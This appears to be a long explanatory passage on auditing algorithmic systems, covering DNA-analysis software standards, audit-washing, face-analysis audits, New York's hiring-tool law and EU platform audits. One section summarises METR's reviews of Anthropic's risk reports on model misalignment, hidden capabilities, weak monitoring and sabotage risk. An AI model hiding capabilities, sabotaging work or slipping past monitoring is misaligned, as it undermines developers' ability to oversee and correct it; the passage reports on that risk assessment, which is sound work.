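Publishing the criteria does not help if they allow an auditor to skip the important tests. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* examines ASB 018, an American standard for testing software that analyses DNA from crime scenes. A laboratory analyst enters DNA data from the scene and from a suspect, and an estimate of how many people contributed to the scene sample. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the evidence fits two explanations, such as that the suspect's DNA is in that sample and that it is not.

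Each laboratory has to test the software before using it in criminal cases. Federal judges have excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. A judge may also count compliance with a standard in favour of admitting the evidence, as one federal court did.

The researchers found five public audit reports, all on a program called STRmix. All five audits complied with the standard when the researchers interpreted it as permissively as they could. They then compared the audits with the standard's goals.

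| Goal of the standard | What the audits did |
|---|---|
| Test the software together with the analyst who uses it | Two gave the software the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate |
| Set expectations for performance in advance | Maryland's reported false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", without having said what it expected |
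| Measure accuracy on samples from one person and simple mixtures from two | All five measured it only on samples from one person |
| Establish which types of sample the software should not be used for | None did |

Leaving out the analyst's estimate removes an important source of error. In one of the New York laboratory's audits, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software excluded true contributors in several of those 25.

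The wording of the standard allowed this. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of wrong estimates, but it doesn't specify how. A laboratory can meet both requirements by measuring accuracy with perfect inputs, then varying the inputs in a separate experiment without measuring accuracy. It still won't know how often an analyst's mistake leads to a wrong answer. A better standard would require laboratories to report the false negative rate for each number of contributors, using analysts' own estimates, and to state the rate above which they will not use the software.

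The study shows what the standard permits but doesn't measure how common poor audits are. The researchers estimate that around 100 American laboratories should have such reports, but they found only five in the public repository they searched. Three of the five predate the standard, and only Maryland's claimed to comply with it.

### How to spot audit-washing

Audit-washing is the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look sounder than it has been shown to be. It doesn't require a false statement. Every sentence in a report may be true while the advertisement based on it gives the wrong impression. Some warning signs are easy to check:

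- The announcement covers more than the audit did. The vendor advertises "fair hiring", for example, but the auditor examined only the ranking of clean test résumés.
- Readers can't get the report, or have to sign a non-disclosure agreement first, as HireVue required.
- The report gives a verdict without the figures behind it, or one metric with no reason for choosing it.
- The report explains failures away. A New York audit of STRmix described false positives as "not a failure" of the software.
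- The company has replaced the version that the auditor tested.

Any one of these can have an innocent explanation, such as a need to protect applicants' data. It helps to ask the company what result would have counted as a failure. If nobody can name one, the company could not have failed the audit, so a good result means very little.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the argument

Companies that develop advanced AI now publish risk assessments and sometimes invite outsiders to review them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, which is known as misalignment. Its supporting claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit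 the harm from some other kinds of misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

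A pass or fail opinion would have recorded the agreement but not the reason for it, which determines how long the conclusion will last. If the risk is low because the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a more capable model could make the conclusion obsolete. Strong evidence about the safeguards might have carried over to the next model.

The review also shows that withholding evidence can leave even a careful reader of everything public too reassured. The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report, they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but had little means of checking the facts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did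 neither.

Two weeks later, a METR team with much more access faced heavier redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers how much is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation. This matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

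In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone deciding whether to prepare stronger safeguards would need to know about the threshold as well as the overall verdict.

### When audits change conduct

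The best-known evidence that an audit can change products comes from the Gender Shades study of face analysis software. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested the three companies named in the original study again, along with two that it had not named. These are the shares of darker-skinned women whose gender each product got wrong:

| Company | Named in the first study? | 2017 test | 2018 test |
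|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and their errors fell sharply. The products of the two unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, performed about as badly as the named companies' products had a year earlier. This fits the idea that public naming put pressure on companies, but it isn't proof, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in the first round and their products may also have been improving. The researchers used the same photographs both times, which makes the results comparable but leaves open whether the named companies had tuned their products to similar images. The gap also hadn't closed everywhere, since IBM's product still failed for about one darker-skinned woman in six.

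It probably helped that the study compared rival companies on the same test, gave each a number that a journalist could quote, and identified a fault that engineers could fix without abandoning the product. The companies would have had to change much more to act on an audit that concluded that the police should not use face recognition at all.

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on AI audits published from 2018 to 2022, and looked at examples from journalism, civil society, government, law firms and consultancies. They found that only some audits led to accountability, and that product recalls, redesigns, bans, changes in company policy and similar results were fairly uncommon. They link an audit's effect to its design, its method and the institutions around it.

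In their comparison, auditors with a contract have a formal role but typically try to reduce the company's liability, while auditors without one struggle to get information. An outside auditor of the supermarket's tool also has to reach someone who can act on the result. A regulator can open an investigation, and the supermarket's directors can cancel the contract for the tool. The audit may change nothing if it appears only in a conference paper that neither of them reads.

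### Notice, objections and new tests

The Gender Shades researchers told the companies about their results before publishing them. Private notice gives a company time to correct mistakes in the audit and start fixing the fault. It also gives the company time to prepare a publicity campaign, threaten legal action or repair only the cases that the auditor tested. The auditor should set a publication date that the company can't move, and choose an earlier date if the system is harming people.

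Auditors who show a company the draft have to decide what it may change. Lam and colleagues would let it point out strictly factual errors and omissions that could have affected the result. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic's comments had led to small changes in wording and method but had not altered their conclusions. A statement like this is worth including in every report, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the auditor made changes to fix errors or to satisfy the company.

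A company may also improve its own evidence after seeing the auditor's criticism. In March 2026, METR (2026) responded to this problem by publishing reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. One covered the version METR first received in February. The other, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered a revised version from March. METR advised readers to use the first review, so the revision did not erase the original criticisms. In that review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found several supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that auditors cannot have for an unreleased model.

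If the audited party disputes the final result, the auditor's response should depend on the objection. The auditor can check a disputed fact against the records and correct the report if needed. If the company disputes the method, the auditor can repeat the calculation using the company's preferred method and publish both results, as someone could have done with the competing definitions of sepsis. If the company disagrees only with the conclusion, the report can include its reply. When a certificate or legal penalty depends on the outcome, someone with no stake in it should hear the appeal. Affected people should be able to appeal too, since an applicant may notice that the auditor never considered career gaps.

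An audit's conclusion applies only to what the auditor examined. METR (2026) stated that the findings of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. The New York laboratory did a new audit when it moved from version 2.4 of STRmix to version 2.7. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* notes that ASB 018 advised laboratories to review their older audits and add to them where necessary, but the public repository contained no updated report for any of the three audits that predated the standard.

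The supermarket should test again if the vendor changes the model, if the recruiter starts reading the top thirty instead of the top fifty, or if a different mix of people begins to apply. A result can also become outdated if the criterion changes. One of the 14 criteria for New York refers to the federal Guidelines on employee selection, which the Justice Department now considers unlawful.

A full audit after every software update would be expensive, but the supermarket could rerun its paired résumés each time and repeat the rest once a year. Each round should mix the old pairs, which allow a comparison over time, with new ones that the vendor has never seen. If the tool improves only on the old pairs, the vendor has probably tuned it to the test.

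## Two legal regimes compared: hiring tools in New York and online platforms in the EU

A law that requires an audit can prescribe the metric or let the auditor choose one. New York City's Local Law 144 requires anyone who audits a hiring tool to compare how often the tool favours each sex and racial group. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year, but the law does not specify what to measure for most of their duties.

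| | Local Law 144 | DSA, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Anyone independent of the employer and the vendor; the city does not approve auditors | An independent firm that the platform chooses |
| Payer | Usually the vendor or the employer | The platform |
| Audited party | The employer, or the vendor if it commissions the audit | The platform or search engine |
| Metric | Impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two | Mostly left to the auditor's judgement |
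| Publication | A summary with the ratios, on the employer's website | The report, without its confidential parts |
| What a bad result requires | Nothing under this law | A written response to the auditor's recommendations |
| Penalty for breaking the law | Up to $500 for a first violation, then $500 to $1,500 for each later one | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

Under both laws, a company that could suffer from a bad result usually chooses and pays the auditor. A New York employer has considerable freedom to decide whether its tool needs an audit and which data to supply. A large platform in the EU must be audited, but its auditor decides what counts as passing.

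### What New York employers have to do

Under New York City's Local Law 144 (2021), an employer may screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results online. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

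The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for having the tool audited, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. A vendor may still commission an audit of its own product and offer the result to customers. The auditor must not work for the vendor or the employer, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped to build, sell or use the tool.

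Employers can inform candidates through a general notice on their careers page, which must explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available. The law firm DLA Piper calls this a right to "opt out" in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), but the city's detailed rules do not require employers to offer an alternative.

Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The penalty for using an unaudited tool every day for 30 days would be at most $44,000, with $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 29. Missing notices could cost an employer more, because each candidate who isn't notified counts as a separate violation. If the supermarket failed to notify 500 applicants, the penalty could reach $250,000 even if every failure happened on the first day.

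### The employer judges whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The department defined this phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer needs an audit if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached another way.

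The argument for auditing the supermarket's tool is stronger than the argument against it. The recruiter reads only the top fifty of 500 applications, so the ranking alone rules out the other 450, and the law treats screening as an employment decision. The department's own examples, in *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*, include software that removes applicants whom human reviewers have already chosen, before they are interviewed. The supermarket could still argue that its recruiter makes the decision and that the ranking counts for no more than shop experience, because the law would not cover the tool if the two had equal weight.

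The supermarket doesn't have to defend its reasoning to anyone, however, because the law sets up no register of hiring tools and doesn't require employers to report that they consider a tool exempt. The rules apply only if a computer at least partly chose the inputs or their weights, so simple software is exempt whatever its effects. For example, a program that a manager had set to reject everyone with less than two years' experience would need no audit.

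This discretion makes it hard to measure how many employers obey the law. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no report broke the law, uses no automated tool, or decided that its tool is exempt. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools treat groups roughly equally, or that employers with worse results found reasons not to publish.

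### The required ratios

If a tool selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the fourteen combinations of the two. The law is therefore stricter than the pymetrics audit, which left out combined groups, but the law does not cover age or disability.

Local Law 144 also does not require an employer to act on the result. The department's rules illustrate the calculation with an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. A real employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking the law. The department says that federal, state and city laws already ban discrimination, so employers have to consult those laws about what to do next. A rejected applicant's lawyer might use such a ratio to support a discrimination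 claim.

Small categories produce unreliable ratios. In another of the department's invented examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do.

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) argue that this 2% exemption excludes some of the groups most vulnerable to bias. They work for Eticas, a company that sells bias audits. In the census figures they cite, several categories fall below 2% of New York's population, including men and women of two or more races. Their concern is reasonable, but the exclusion is only partial, because the auditor must still justify it and publish the category's applicant count and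 selection rate, from which a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

The calculation excludes applicants who don't state their sex or race, but the summary must include the number excluded. The department does not let auditors infer these applicants' race from names or addresses. This rule avoids the errors such guesses introduce, but it means an employer with few answers has to use other data.

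### Pooled data

That other data can come from other employers. A vendor may combine records from many employers into one audit, and each employer may rely on the result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The employers need not be hiring for similar jobs.

Pooling gives the auditor enough people to detect differences that one employer's records would be too small to show. It can also hide one employer's problem, as in this invented case:

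| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supermarket | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.50 |
| The vendor's other customers | 380 of 1,800 (21%) | 360 of 1,800 (20%) | 0.95 |
| Everyone together | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 1.00 |

The supermarket selects women at half the rate of men, yet it could post a ratio of 1.00 on its website. An applicant who read the summary would learn how the tool performs on average across the vendor's customers, but not how it performs at the supermarket. Publishing both ratios would solve this, at least for employers with enough applicants.

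Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also found that the racial breakdown in some published audits did not look like New York's, which suggests that the data came from elsewhere. They want the law to require New York data from the previous twelve months. The department requires records of the tool's real use where enough exist, but it does not restrict where or when employers collected them and asks only that the summary explain any limits. Employers may use invented test data if real records are too few, and the department set no standards for that data, to leave room for better practices to develop.

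### Comparing shares above the median

Many tools give candidates a score instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each category that scored above it. A category's impact ratio is its share divided by the highest share of any category.

This can miss the decision that matters to candidates. For example, an employer might receive applications from 100 people in each of two groups and interview the 20 with the highest scores.

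| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 100 | |
| Scored above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Interviewed | 18 | 2 | 0.11 |

This would happen if most of group B's better candidates scored just above the median, while many of group A's scored far above it. If both groups had the same chance of an interview, a split this uneven would happen less than once in 2,000 times. Yet the ratio the law prescribes for scores is a perfect 1.0.

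The ratio the employer must publish depends on how it describes the tool. If the software sends the top 20 to interview, it selects candidates, and the auditor must report the ratio of 0.11. If the software only produces scores and a recruiter invites the top 20, the employer can argue that the rule for scores applies and publish the ratio of 1.0, even though the candidates' chances are the same. These calculations are the minimum the rules require, so a careful auditor can report both.

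The department had first proposed comparing average scores but changed the calculation after public comments. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows that both versions can miss a disparity between groups whose scores have the same average and median but a different spread. Suppose two groups' scores are normally distributed with an average of 50 and standard deviations of 8 and 12. Both versions give a ratio of 1, but an employer that interviews everyone who scores above 66 will invite about 2.3% of the first group and 9.1% of the second, a ratio of 0.25.

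Filippi and colleagues, who worked for the audit company Holistic AI, then used real data from a recruitment company. Ten models had scored 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100, and the company accepted those who scored above 50. The researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each model once for gender and once for ethnicity, which made 20 tests. In 16 of them, the official ratio led to the same verdict as the company's real cut-off. In three of the other four, the real cut-off revealed a disparity that the official ratio missed. This company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, and discrepancies could be larger for an employer that interviews only the top tenth.

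They propose calculating the impact ratio at every possible cut-off, then reporting either the average ratio or the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. This suits a vendor that doesn't know how many people each customer will interview. An employer that always interviews the top tenth can simply report the ratio at that cut-off, because including cut-offs it never uses in an average could make its result look better or worse than it is. The researchers' formulas do let an auditor give more weight to the most likely cut-offs, though.

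### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on such laws, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's auditors interviewed officials, made test calls to the city's complaints line, and repeated the department's check of 32 companies with published bias audits.

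The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, data and methods, and how the companies had published the results. The violations were unproven, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook for these checks or consulted the city's technology office.

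All 32 companies had published an audit, so they had at least tried to comply. The check could not reveal anything about employers without a published audit, and *Null Compliance* suggests that these are the great majority.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few, partly because of flaws in the complaints system. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

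The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to track complaints properly, check that audits are repeated every year, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, which makes its claim that violations are not widespread hard to test.

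The department has become more active in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm to its clients, says that the department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. More staff would address the department's complaint about resources, but they would still need a way to find employers that have quietly decided they are exempt.

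New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees.

### Four platform audits and their tests

The DSA's annual audits cover a much wider range of duties, from removing illegal content to protecting children. EU rules require the auditor's evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but set no threshold for how much is enough. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines how auditors used this freedom in the first round of reports, published in late 2024.

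The researchers compared the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three duties that depend on algorithms. The accounting firm EY audited the first three platforms, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. Both followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work on matters other than past accounts. It relies on techniques from financial auditing: inspecting documents, watching staff, questioning managers, obtaining confirmation from outsiders and repeating procedures.

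| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options were available and easy to reach | Tried to establish whether recommendations changed properly throughout the period, but lacked evidence |
| Don't use profiling to target ads at minors | Stated that YouTube sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
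| Don't use sensitive data, such as health or religion, to target ads | Checked that advertisers could choose only from permitted options | Noted that contracts made others responsible for the data in an advertiser's campaign | Tested whether the system blocked ads containing forbidden keywords |

The first row shows how much the choice of test matters. Users who turn off personalised recommendations want to see different videos. EY's test on YouTube would detect a switch that did nothing, at least on the day of the test. Its test on Facebook and Instagram might miss one, because a switch that does nothing can still be easy to find. EY carried out both tests, so different traditions at different firms can't be the only reason for the inconsistency.

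None of the three advertising tests shows whether a platform uses sensitive data. A company could avoid the word "diabetes" and choose only permitted options, yet still reach people with diabetes by targeting those who read about blood sugar monitors. A contract can make someone else responsible for such targeting, but it doesn't show whether it happens. An auditor would have to run test ads, or set up accounts with different medical interests and compare the ads they receive.

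Solarova and colleagues also find it suspicious that the Facebook and Instagram reports are nearly identical. This may be unfair to EY, because one company runs both platforms and may use the same controls on each. Their stronger complaint is that the reports give little sign of whether EY looked for differences.

The researchers read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential parts may describe better tests. For example, EY published no figures for how accurately YouTube identifies minors, but it may have given them to the European Commission, which receives the reports. Parents and researchers can still read only the public version. Platforms must repeat the audits every year, and auditors may have improved their methods since the first round.

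### How "reasonable certainty" became stated age

The ban on profiled advertising to minors applies when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. For Facebook and Instagram, EY took this to mean that the user had stated an age under 18. Meta showed no ads at all to users it identified as minors, so it complied under this interpretation.

Stated age is a weak basis for the metric because children lie about their age. Suppose 1,000 minors use a platform and 300 of them gave an adult's date of birth. If the platform withholds ads from only the other 700, it scores 70% against true age but 100% against stated age, because the second calculation leaves out the 300.

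EY's interpretation has some legal support. Under the DSA, platforms don't have to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor, and estimating everyone's age from their behaviour would be intrusive. But a platform may already hold strong evidence, such as a profile that names the user's school year, and it is hard to see why it should ignore that evidence and trust the date of birth. In the same year, EY also reported that YouTube considers various data sources to distinguish minors from adults, so EY accepted two meanings of the same phrase.

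Solarova and colleagues suggest a behavioural test instead. The auditor creates sock-puppet accounts aged 14 to 17 and others aged 18 to 25, and gives both groups the same mix of interests, such as gaming and fitness. Each account uses the platform for up to an hour a day over, say, 20 days. The auditor then counts the ads that match each account's interests. If the minors' accounts don't receive significantly fewer matching ads than the adults' accounts, the researchers would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

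That conclusion doesn't follow. A test with too few accounts could easily fail to find a significant difference even if the platform protects minors well. A platform that profiled nobody would also show no difference between the age groups, and so would fail the test. Comparing minors with other minors would be better. If 15-year-old gaming fans see more gaming ads than 15-year-old fitness fans do, something is matching ads to interests. The auditor would then have to rule out ads that merely fit the video being watched, for example by having both groups watch some of the same videos.

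The proposed test also relies on stated age, since the platform's only information about age is what the script enters. To examine the problem that EY's interpretation leaves out, the auditor would need accounts with a stated age of 20 that behave like a 14-year-old's. The behavior would have to be convincing, which is difficult because scripts do not imitate people very well.

### Why the more candid auditor gave the worse opinion

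KPMG wrote that it could not determine whether TikTok's recommendations had changed appropriately "throughout the entire Evaluation Period", because it could not obtain enough evidence about all the changes to the system. Solarova and colleagues report that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones even though their auditors faced similar difficulties.

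The different questions explain much of this. An auditor can find out in a few minutes whether a menu exists, but finding out whether it worked properly for about ten months requires evidence from the whole period, and TikTok's system was changing throughout. KPMG asked the harder question and could not answer it, so its negative conclusion is not evidence that TikTok's controls worked worse than YouTube's or Facebook's.

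KPMG was still right not to give a positive opinion. If missing evidence led to a pass, platforms would have a reason to keep poor records. But readers need to know whether the auditor found a fault or could not tell. KPMG made this distinction when it issued a disclaimer of opinion on TikTok's duty to protect minors. If auditors used disclaimers more widely, readers would not mistake an admission of uncertainty for a finding of failure.

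The pattern creates a worrying incentive because platforms choose and pay their auditors. A platform could prefer a firm that asks easier questions, and a firm that wants to keep its client could learn to ask them. Four reports from two firms, with only one from KPMG, are too few to show that this happens. The European Commission can reduce the risk by investigating platforms itself, as it was already doing with TikTok when KPMG wrote its report.

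### Weighing fixed and open metrics

A fixed metric should make results comparable. New York's required summaries include the number of people in each category and their selection or scoring rates, so anyone can check the arithmetic. Two auditors with the same data should also get the same ratios, so an employer has less to gain from looking for a lenient auditor. By contrast, a reader can't compare YouTube's positive result on user controls with Facebook's, because EY tested different things on each platform.

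New York's results are less comparable than they seem, though, because employers can publish different figures under the name "impact ratio". One may publish a ratio for its own interviews, another a ratio for scores above the median, and a third the average for a vendor's customers across the country. Several of the problems that the Comptroller's auditors identified concerned data, methods and independence, which a formula does not determine.

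Leaving the metric open can let auditors choose a test that fits the system better. A rule written before 2023 might have told auditors to check only that platforms offer a menu, and KPMG could not then have tested whether the menu kept working. New York's rule requires a comparison at the median, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants. Solarova and colleagues want more consistent tests, but they warn that too much standardisation could produce rules that don't suit different platforms or keep up with changes.

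Companies can exploit either design. If a vendor knows that only the share above the median counts, it can choose the version of its model that scores best on that measure. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 candidates. One version puts 60 from A and 40 from B above the median, a ratio of 0.67. Another puts 50 from each group above it, a ratio of 1.0, but ranks the same 20 people at the top. If the employer interviews only those 20, the vendor can switch to the second version and report a large improvement even though the same people get interviews. With an open metric, a platform that can find an auditor with an easier test doesn't need to change its system.

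Eticas, an audit firm, used New York's fixed calculations to build software that it says costs a fraction of a manual audit, which matters to a small employer. It also says the impact ratio is an understandable choice because calculating it doesn't require knowing which applicants were truly suitable. But it calls the ratio misleading as the only measure of fairness, and wants audits to follow candidates beyond the model to the job offer. In the EU, the accounting firms' methods can cover a platform's security, staffing and moderation policies, which sock-puppet accounts can't examine. Solarova and colleagues therefore want behavioural tests to supplement the existing audits, not replace them.

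Connecticut has chosen a third approach, described in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Its new law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires employers to notify people about automated tools, not to conduct bias audits. When judging a discrimination claim, courts may consider whether the employer tested for bias. This gives employers a reason to choose a test that would convince a judge, which could be more suitable than a fixed ratio. But the applicant would have to bring a claim first, without published figures to suggest that it was worthwhile.

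The most promising design sets a compulsory minimum and lets auditors add other tests, with an explanation of why they suit the system. For hiring tools, the minimum should be the ratio at the stage where candidates are actually rejected, calculated for the employer's own applicants as well as any pool. For platforms, it could be a test of user controls, run several times a year, that compares recommendations before and after a change and includes control accounts to measure random variation. This design would cost more than either law's present minimum, and the regulator would have to update the tests as systems change.

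Auditors under both laws depend heavily on what the audited company gives them, so a minimum is only as good as that data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of audited systems, running each one to check that the data matches its real behaviour. They sell audits and might gain from such a rule, but it would also expose careless auditors. Random checks would suit a department with few staff, because every company that might be chosen would have to prepare for one.

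Random checks of audited systems would still miss employers that never commission an audit. New York could reach some of them by requiring every employer that screens candidates with software to publish a short statement of what the software does and the grounds for any exemption the employer claims. The supermarket, for example, would have to explain publicly why it does not consider a ranking that eliminates 450 of 500 applicants the main factor in rejecting them.
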